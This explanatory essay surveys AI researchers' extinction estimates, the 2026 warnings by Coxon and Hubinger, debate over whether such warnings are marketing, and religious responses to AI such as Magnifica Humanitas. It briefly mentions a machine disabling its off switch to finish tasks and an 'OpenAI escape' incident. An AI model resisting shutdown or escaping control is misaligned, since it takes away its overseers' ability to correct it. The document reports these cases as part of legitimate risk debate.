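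The spread of answers matters as much as the middle. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of participants gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that non-experts cannot defer to a consensus, because the field has none.

Participants also gave inconsistent answers about timing. Their median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When Grace and her colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead, the median date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so many participants were probably giving rough impressions.

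Fear of catastrophe did not lead participants to agree on policy. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. But 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. More participants were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83 percent) than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46 percent).

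In a larger survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk. This is compatible with the previous results, because someone can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of the century and still worry more about fraud this year.

### Who did not answer

About 90 percent of the people Grace contacted in 2024 did not respond. Of those who did, 51 percent put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Depending on how the others would have answered, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent. The survey is therefore informative only if the people who answered resemble those who did not.

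Grace offers some evidence that concern about AI risk had little effect on who answered the 2023 survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Participants who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else, 5 percent, so activists cannot have produced that figure by answering in large numbers.

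*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event at Harvard where the organisers put a similar question to an audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The average answer before the event was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

Grace's sample probably also under-represents employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Company researchers tend to expect faster progress, so this may make the results too low, or it may make little difference.

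### Concerned but unfamiliar with the arguments

A researcher may call the risk serious without knowing the reasons others give for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, and reports that 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

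Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a weak commitment. In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. That share and the share who said researchers should be concerned add up to more than 100 percent, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements. The survey also found that 42 percent thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

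Field also reports that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot. That figure does not match the detailed results, in which 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. By either figure, most participants could not have based their view on this argument.

The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that clearer explanations might persuade them, but people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. It is unclear from this sample which explanation is right, because only about 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and only about ten participants were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

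More recently, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on the Romanian site Playtech.ro, reports that almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. About 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few participants, even a random sample could be off by about 10 percentage points.

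### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts for forecasts and compares them with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

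| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Two people could accept every figure in the table and still give very different overall estimates if one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress.

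The Institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster 70 percent, but members of the public only 35 percent.

The panel's exact wording matters. It covers a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far short of extinction, but not a permanent loss of control in which few people die. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 percent, which the Institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute corrected this after a reader objected.

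### Why people signed the pause letter

Public letters are a poorer guide to opinion than surveys because people can sign the same text for different reasons. The March 2023 pause letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Soon afterwards, Struckman and Kupiec, then MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

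Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not accept the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. The signatories wanted to attract the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Some also hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious when their competitors were not.

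Struckman and Kupiec sorted the signatories' worries into three groups:

| Group | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Root of the problem | Developers do not understand or align their systems; bad engineering |
| Direct effects | Misinformation and manipulation; unhealthy attachment to AI; breakdown of trust; bad actors |
| Indirect effects | Lost jobs; "AI colonialism"; concentrated power; damage to the environment |

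Extinction is not among these headings. The worries about engineering, bad actors and power belong to the assurance and misuse arguments, while many people with no technical training share the concerns about jobs and the environment. The sample is small, and people who answer an email about a letter they signed may have more to explain than those who don't. The responses are still enough to show that signing the letter is not evidence of a high p(doom).

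*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that company employees signed in July, was more modest than the pause letter. Its 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, wanted the option to slow automated AI research but did not yet call for a slowdown.

### What a stated 10 percent means

When researchers give a 10 percent probability for an outcome of superintelligence, they are describing how strongly they believe it will happen. A surgeon who says that an operation kills 10 percent of patients has usually counted deaths among earlier patients, but nobody can do this for superintelligence. One way to measure the strength of a belief is to compare two bets. In the first, you win a prize if the event happens. In the second, you win the same prize if you draw the one black ball from a bag of ten. If you would be equally happy with either bet,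 your probability for the event is 10 percent.

Probability estimates can be judged by the forecaster's record. Over many forecasts, events that a careful forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten. But no one has a record of forecasting human extinction, and no one would be alive to be rewarded for predicting it correctly.

The numbers are also very sensitive to their ingredients. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone sees a 50 percent chance of superintelligence in the next decade, a 40 percent chance that it would have dangerous aims if it arrived, and a 50 percent chance that people would then fail to stop it. The overall risk is

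0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

A more worried colleague who puts the three numbers at 80, 60 and 80 percent gets 38 percent, while a calmer one who puts each at 20 percent gets 0.8 percent. Their answers differ almost fiftyfold, although neither was certain at any step.

The way the question is asked can matter even more. Grace mentions an earlier study in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. She notes that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant a tiny number would be more likely to write 0 or 1 percent than 5 percent.

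In an October interview with *The Guardian*, Hinton estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction in the coming decades but said he was not making a prediction. He wanted to convey that the danger was real and serious, and added that nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of overturning, according to the Chinese site DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. He once told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

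LeCun rightly calls these percentages gut feelings, but his own estimate, which Field describes as effectively zero, is one too. There are no past cases from which to calculate the risk, so anyone who is confident that it is negligible needs an argument as much as someone who thinks it is large.

People also use the same number for quite different events. In another example, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm.

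| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2024 | Extinction or comparable disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% |
| Forecasting panel, if progress is rapid | AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| MIT panel, without more safeguards | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | A decade | Over 10% |

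People easily lose these differences when they repeat the figures. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median answer to Grace's survey as something like a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all". But the question also covered disempowerment, and Grace suspects that many participants were thinking of something other than extinction. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) placed the danger Hubinger warned of in "this decade". He had written "within the next decade", a period that ends about six years later.

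### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He thought Anthropic's employees understood the stakes but felt they had to get there first because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

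Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's announcement drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Other researchers supported them. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". When the BBC asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure, he called it "not an unreasonable estimate" but said nobody really knew how to make such an estimate. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it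 would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1 percent.

Others were dismissive. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that month that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, on Josh Marshall's politics site Talking Points Memo, compares the estimates to late-night dorm-room talk and objects that most of the insiders know little about the fields, such as biology, from which they expect the catastrophe to come.

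That objection has some merit, since someone can know how to train a network without knowing how epidemics spread. It applies less to claims about whether developers can control their systems, because that is the insiders' area of expertise. Even Marcus, who thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, found Coxon's account of the two companies disconcerting and plausible.

### Marketing, regulation and status

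Many critics doubted that the warnings were sincere. Their suspicions take three main forms.

One reason to doubt the warnings are sincere is that they can help sell the product. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can serve as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The timing also looked suspicious, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that might value it at $2 trillion.

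Another suspicion is that companies want rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The last is that people building AI gain status by calling it the most dangerous technology in history, since this implies that their work is the most important. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) combines this suspicion with the charge that the warnings are marketing. It argues that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect demanding unprecedented investment, and that their fantasy distracts people from the damage AI already does.

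A warning can be sincere and still help to sell a product. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网, summarises a discussion between Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology news site TechCrunch, and her colleague Sean O'Kane. Korosec thought many researchers and executives were truly worried, but that investors might take the danger as a sign of technical leadership. O'Kane replied that incidents such as the OpenAI escape suggested that companies did not fully understand what their models were doing, and did not look like polished publicity.

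### Evidence that the fear is real

Alexander (2026) argues against these suspicions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Most participants in Grace's survey were academics with no AI company to promote, yet half of them put the risk at 10 percent or more. Bengio has never worked for a leading AI company, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Anyone who attributes the warnings to the companies' interests has to explain why so many people without those interests agree.

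Some insiders also risked or gave up a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks that Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Such choices are good evidence against a financial motive, but weaker evidence against a wish for status, because a resignation can make an unknown researcher famous within a day. They also show only that the people who left were sincere, since the executives who stayed made no such sacrifice.

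Dario Amodei's record is evidence that he means what he says. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, he took part in a long recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. He is therefore very unlikely to have invented either idea to help Anthropic sell shares in 2026, although the company may still have welcomed the attention.

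Coxon reported that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If the warnings were marketing, one would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Outsiders cannot check either statement, but both men were in a position to know.

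Palisade Research later published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Palisade found the interviewees through personal contacts and admits that they are not representative, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the average employee thinks.

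The interviews are more useful for understanding why people who fear AI continue to build it. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Nanda would leave if he did not think his own work reduced the risk. Coxon cited the race to build AI. Either reason could be sincere or a convenient excuse. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how little choice they have and could stop on their own. People who continue to build AI are therefore not necessarily lying about the danger, but it is fair to ask how much they would give up to avoid it.

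### When a motive matters

Even if Anthropic had warned of extinction purely to sell software, the calculation that a machine can complete more tasks by disabling its off switch would give the same result. Critics who only question the motive have not said which premise is false. Motive doesn't settle the question on the other side either. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need and LeCun runs an AI company, but neither fact shows that they are wrong.

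Motive matters more when people have to take someone's word. Anyone can check Omohundro's reasoning, but only Anthropic can count how much of its code Claude writes, and only Coxon's colleagues know what they told him. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers Palisade interviewed, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Listeners can discount that kind of testimony without discounting the arguments, and can ask for evidence from people the companies don't pay.

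### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Testimony from inside the companies is also weaker evidence if employees are afraid to give it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

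The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has good reasons to protect some secrets, such as model weights or unfixed security flaws. But even if OpenAI applied a reasonable rule correctly, it may have made its other employees more cautious. If so, they may now express less worry in public than they feel, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts.

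## Religious critics

Technical researchers mostly raise outcome objections to advanced AI, meaning that they object to what it may cause. If someone could prove that it would stay under control and out of the wrong hands, most of them would have little left to object to. An objection in principle, by contrast, is the claim that an act is wrong in itself, however well it turns out.

Some religious objections to AI concern its failures, while others would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. If a chatbot heard confessions, gave wise advice and never revealed a secret, it would satisfy a Catholic who worried only about leaks, but not one who believes that only a priest can absolve sins.

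Religious leaders make both kinds of objection. In a 2025 letter to Congress, the American Catholic bishops warned that automated decisions in schools and hospitals could be biased, and that data centres need a great deal of water and power, according to Blaze Media's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026). Better engineering could remove these problems, but it would not satisfy the evangelical leaders who published a statement of principles on AI in 2019. *Evangelicals Flip Out Over Medical AI*, a hostile blog post, quotes a passage in which they deny that anyone should assign technology "human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency".

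### Babel and Jerusalem

The Catholic Church has written more about AI than most religious bodies. In 2020 the Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short list of principles that Microsoft and IBM signed. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note comparing human and artificial intelligence. Pope Leo XIV then devoted his first encyclical, a letter of high teaching authority, to AI. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* says the encyclical goes beyond the earlier note mainly in scope and authority.

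Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the conditions of factory workers. At the launch ten days later, Leo XIV said that AI was bringing a change of similar size, perhaps with greater consequences (Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026)).

The encyclical contrasts two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis, the people of Babel try to build a tower that reaches heaven, to make themselves secure and famous, and God scatters them. Leo sees the same temptation in technology that builds a future which "excludes God and reduces the other to a means" (quoted in Mint's *AI has a god problem*). In the other story, Nehemiah finds Jerusalem's walls in ruins and gathers its discouraged people to rebuild them, with each group repairing its own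 stretch. Leo compared this with his experience as a missionary in Peru, where he learned after the floods of 2017 that rebuilding also means restoring trust between people.

Leo uses the contrast between the two stories to ask whom the work serves and who takes part in it. The contrast is not an argument against technology, because both stories are about builders. But a system could pass every safety test and still resemble Babel if a few people built it to rule the rest.

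### Power and the call to disarm AI

Leo also criticises what his predecessor, Pope Francis, called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating everything, including people, as material to control and judging every choice by its efficiency. A hospital manager who thinks this way might count the minutes a nurse spends talking to a dying patient as waste. Leo's standard is the development of "each man and the whole man", a phrase he takes from Paul VI. "Each" means that nobody may be left behind, and "whole" means that nobody is merely a source of output or data.

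This habit becomes more dangerous when a few private companies have most of the power. *Rerum Novarum* said in 1891 that a small number of very rich men had laid a yoke on the labouring poor. Leo XIV's concern about private power is close to Kokotajlo's fear of superintelligences that obey a handful of people. Rabbi Harris Bor of the London School of Jewish Studies similarly told a summit in Athens that AI's power "is concentrated in the hands of a few but could empower the many" (Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith in an AI future* (2026)).

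Catholic teaching has its own answer to concentrated power in subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should not take over decisions that families, towns or other smaller bodies can make well. *Antiqua et Nova* applied this principle to the governance of AI. Subsidiarity is hard to reconcile with confining powerful AI to a few approved developers, though it allows a national or international authority to act where smaller ones cannot, as in an epidemic.

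Leo calls on the world to "disarm" AI. He chose the word to attract attention, and he is drawing a comparison with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He had heard of autonomous weapons that people can hardly govern, and of algorithms that use biased data to deny people health care or jobs. The disarmament he wants goes beyond weapons. He says AI must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", and should serve everyone, as he thinks nuclear energy should.

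The comparison is weaker as a guide to policy. Inspectors cannot count "logics" the way they count warheads, and a hospital and an army may use the same model on the same day. Leo did not claim otherwise. He said that the Church has no technical answers and instead offers a wisdom about human beings.

### Losing control by giving it away

In paragraph 98, Leo writes that people "cultivate" AI systems more than they "build" them, and that the systems' inner workings remain unknown. He took this point from technical discussion, and it matches what researchers mean by opacity. Engineers respond to it by asking for better evidence before anyone uses a system, while Leo asks who will answer for what the system does, since he holds that decisions about technology "must never be separated from conscience and responsibility".

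Researchers fear that people will become unable to control AI, while many religious critics fear that people will stop trying to. Even a perfect off switch would not prevent the second outcome, because people must still be willing to decide when to use it. In October 2026 the main Swiss churches, Catholic and Protestant, published joint guidelines called "Humanity in the Digital Age". The Pillar's *Concern for humanity, relationships drives Swiss religious leaders' AI guidelines* quotes their view that the deepest danger is "people voluntarily surrendering their freedom and responsibility", out of resignation or for convenience, rather than what machines can do.

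The Pillar ran the guidelines through several AI detectors, which indicated that AI had written much of the text. A spokesperson for the Swiss bishops replied that the churches had deliberately used AI for research, editing and translation, and that reviewers had sent more than 200 comments on the draft. She said the working group and the churches had kept full responsibility for the text. The episode shows how hard the principle is to apply, because readers cannot tell from the finished document how much of the judgement was human and have to trust the people who signed it.

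Some religious leaders also share the researchers' fear. The Christian Post reported that about a dozen American evangelicals wrote to President Trump, expressing optimism about AI but warning of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control". Russell or Bengio could have written this warning, which does not depend on the Bible.

### The image of God

In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image. For Jews and Christians, this gives every person a worth that does not depend on ability, so a newborn has as much worth as a physicist. The National Association of Evangelicals, which represents American evangelicals, had already based its approach to AI policy on this belief when it issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026. It argues that because people bear God's image, those who develop, use and regulate AI must uphold human dignity, and lawmakers must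 protect the most vulnerable. Southern Baptist leaders likewise call people "fundamentally distinct" from machines in Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026).

The definition of the image of God matters more now than it used to. Many earlier theologians located it mainly in reason. If it were only reason, a machine that proves famous theorems might seem to share in the image, or people might seem to have lost what made them special. Other theologians locate it in a person's relationship with God and other people, or in the task of caring for creation, and a machine's intelligence does not threaten these views.

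*Magnifica Humanitas* refuses to equate human and artificial intelligence because of this wider view. In a passage quoted in The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself*, Leo writes that AI systems have no body, "do not feel joy or pain", do not mature through relationships, and have no moral conscience. They may surpass people at many tasks, but he does not think that the purpose of intelligence is to perform tasks.

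This view also explains why the Vatican distrusts transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Its 2008 instruction on bioethics, *Dignitas Personae*, objected that anyone who tries to create a new type of human being is trying to take the Creator's place. Leo said at the launch that each person has a freedom, an inner life and a calling to love and worship "that no machine can replace or block". Curing a disease respects such a person, whereas trying to replace people with something better assumes that their worth depended on their performance.

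In 1950, Turing answered a religious argument that no machine can think because God has given an immortal soul to every man and woman but not to any machine. He objected that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to a machine if he saw fit. He added that engineers who built such a machine would be usurping God's power no more than parents do when they have children. His reply addresses the claim that a thinking machine is impossible, but not the claims that machines of the present kind have no soul or that people have no right to try to give them one.

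Hindu thought offers another way to separate intelligence from the self. The Katha Upanishad, a Sanskrit scripture more than two thousand years old, compares a person to a chariot in which the self is the passenger, the intellect is the driver, the mind is the reins and the senses are the horses. In the Advaita Vedanta school, the intellect belongs to the material world and only the self is conscious. A machine could therefore have a superb intellect without being conscious. People who hold this view have no reason to be surprised when AI surpasses them at mathematics, or to conclude that it is conscious.

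### Idolatry and playing God

Idolatry means giving a human creation the trust or worship that belongs to God. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that AI may be even more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can at least seem to speak. A Christian statement presented in *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026) applies the prophets' warnings to people who trust the works of their own hands, but does not condemn computing or deny its benefits. The 2019 evangelical statement says AI "is not worthy of man's hope, worship, or love".

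The same argument appears in the Qur'an, where Abraham asks his people how they can worship what they carve themselves when God created both them and the things they make. For Muslims, treating anything as God's equal is the gravest sin. An AI system can become an idol without being evil, and the more reliable it is, the more tempted people may be to trust it completely.

One form of idolatry worries engineers as well as believers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, quoted in Mint, is uneasy when people give AI models "religious force" or let the models make judgments for them, and he regards this as a safety problem. The safety objection would be much weaker if a model never made mistakes, but a believer would still object to worshipping it.

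Another charge, that of "playing God", is aimed at AI's makers rather than its users. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel thinks AI has revived an ancient urge to play God, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. In a well-known saying of the prophet Muhammad, God will challenge the makers of images on the Day of Resurrection to bring their creations to life, which they cannot do. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, attributed the ambition to AI itself, preaching that "AI wants to be God".

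Critics of the "playing God" argument reply that people said the same of vaccines and lightning rods. If playing God means interfering with nature, ordinary medicine counts too. Those who make the argument therefore have to name a power that people may not use, such as making a conscious being, and explain why they may not. A more modest version is that people lack God's knowledge and goodness, so they should expect to do God's work badly. This version is about outcomes, and Wiener made much the same point about machines that grant wishes literally.

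Jewish tradition has long discussed the golem, an artificial man. In the Talmud, the rabbi Rava makes one and sends it to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to it. When it does not answer, he tells it to return to its dust. The story does not condemn Rava for making it. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided that it could not, partly because Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed it if that had been murder. Ashkenazi treated the status of an artificial being as a question for legal argument. Since chatbots answer when spoken to, a rabbi who relied on the golem's silence would face a harder case today.

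### Who answers for the machine

Religious ethics usually assumes that someone who does wrong can admit it, make amends and be forgiven. A machine can produce an apology, but according to Leo it has no conscience and so cannot repent. If an army or a company leaves a grave decision to a machine, there may be no one to answer for any wrong that results.

In the Talmud, someone who sends an agent to commit a sin is normally not liable for the agent's act, because the agent should have obeyed God instead of the sender. In the tractate *Bava Metzia*, Ravina limits this rule to agents who are themselves bound by the commandments. A courtyard that acquires stolen property for its owner has no such duties, so the owner is liable. By this reasoning, people who use an AI system to do wrong cannot shift the blame onto it.

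In the Qur'an, God offers a "trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which decline it, and human beings accept it. Many Muslim commentators take the trust to be moral responsibility, and on that reading people cannot hand it to an object. Buddhist texts record the Buddha as teaching that karma is intention, so a Buddhist would judge an automated killing by the intentions of the people who built, bought and switched on the weapon. This reasoning does not depend on belief in a creator or an image of God.

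The bishops' demand for human oversight follows from the same idea, but a human signature alone does not make anyone accountable for a decision. Blaze Media gives the example of a manager who approves an AI system's rejection of a qualified job applicant and cannot explain it. Accountability would require systems that people can question, so the bishops face the same problem of opacity as the engineers. In September 2026, about 30 bishops spent two and a half hours with experts from four technology companies, and more than a dozen then went to lobby Congress.

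Leaders of different faiths can agree on such demands despite their religious differences. In January 2023 a representative of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah signed the Rome Call, and Buddhist and Hindu leaders were among those who signed it at Hiroshima in 2024. In October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement that AI must remain under human control (Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). An atheist engineer could also accept the statement's five principles, which are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good (National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*).

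### Believers who welcome AI

Most of these leaders do not oppose AI. Leo said, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence." The 2019 evangelical statement also tells Christians that they "must not fear the future", according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*. Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, hopes that AI will help each person flourish, but wants its developers to make it "as morally good as we make it powerful". Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, sees "transformational opportunities" in AI and argues that believers must shape it before it shapes them (Kim 2026, in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*).

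Others value it for practical reasons. Roy Moran, who founds churches in Kansas City, told The Lion that AI helps teams clean up recordings of Scripture in languages with few other resources. "It's just a tool", he said. Southern Baptist leaders and the Swiss churches reject this view because they hold that technology is never neutral. In a survey by the research firm Barna, 48 percent of respondents would let AI help with their spiritual growth, so many churchgoers may be less wary than the people who write the statements.

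Wealth also affects the choice. DeLashmutt (2026), in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, thinks North Atlantic fears are justified, but argues that resistance can be a luxury for institutions rich in inherited resources. A seminary with a great library can do without an AI research assistant that a poor seminary needs. Asian Catholic bishops, meeting in Macau in October 2026, called AI "a Gift and an opportunity for humanity". They also listed its harms in their region, including exploited workers, forced labour in online-scam compounds and the misrepresentation of Asian religions (Daily Tribune, *Asian bishops urge safeguards on artificial intelligence use*, 2026).

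Religious belief does not determine a person's view of how fast AI should develop, either. Hutchinson connects AI with the end of the world in the Book of Revelation, but he hopes it will cure diseases and agrees with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. Researchers who expect a catastrophe want to prevent it, whereas Hutchinson thinks the end of the world is part of God's plan and worries about people who are not ready for it.

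### What the debate over embryos had in common with this one

Religious critics have objected to research before. In 1987 the Vatican ruled in *Donum Vitae* that no aim, however noble, could justify experiments on living human embryos that were not meant to benefit the embryo. This objection is one of principle and would stand even if the experiments cured every disease, because the Church holds that the embryo must be treated as a person from conception.

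Religious believers also disagreed about embryo research. Many Jewish authorities permitted it on embryos outside the womb, partly because the Talmud regards an embryo in its first forty days as mere water. All sides accepted that nobody may use a person merely as a means, but they argued about who counts as a person.

The same concern for the person leads to different conclusions about embryo research and AI. In embryo research, the alleged victim is the embryo being experimented on, so a critic who believes it is a person has to oppose the experiment. Training a neural network does not destroy anyone. The Church can therefore object in principle to worshipping AI and to some of its uses, such as letting a machine decide to kill, without objecting to AI research as such. This would change if the network itself could suffer. The question of who counts as a person would then return, but this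 time the Church would be denying that the research subject is a person.

### Chris Olah's reply at the Vatican

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on how neural networks work internally, spoke at the launch of the encyclical. His remarks, published by Anthropic (2026), are the most direct answer by a technical researcher to a religious critic of AI. He began by conceding Leo's point about power, saying that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressure, and under "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He therefore wanted critics whom those incentives could not influence.

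He also denied that computer scientists should settle the matter alone. Mathematics and programming make the models possible, he said, but what character a model should have is a question for religion, philosophy and society at large. He asked the Church for help with three problems:

- AI may displace workers on a very large scale, and no mechanism exists for sharing the gains with poor countries.
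- Families need an idea of what a good life looks like when AI is everywhere.
- Nobody knows what AI models are. His team had found "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and he did not know what that meant.

Olah's last point came close to contradicting his host. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch*, citing The New York Times, reports that he had seen an advance copy of the encyclical and was so alarmed by its denial that AI is conscious that he proposed withdrawing from the event. Hale (2026), in *NYT*, a newsletter on the Pope, adds that Anthropic then lobbied Leo's advisers, but Leo did not change his position. Rabbi Mois Navon, a former computer engineer who wrote his dissertation on machine consciousness, had already concluded from a dinner with Olah's team in April that they were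 relating to Claude "like a conscious being" (The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*).

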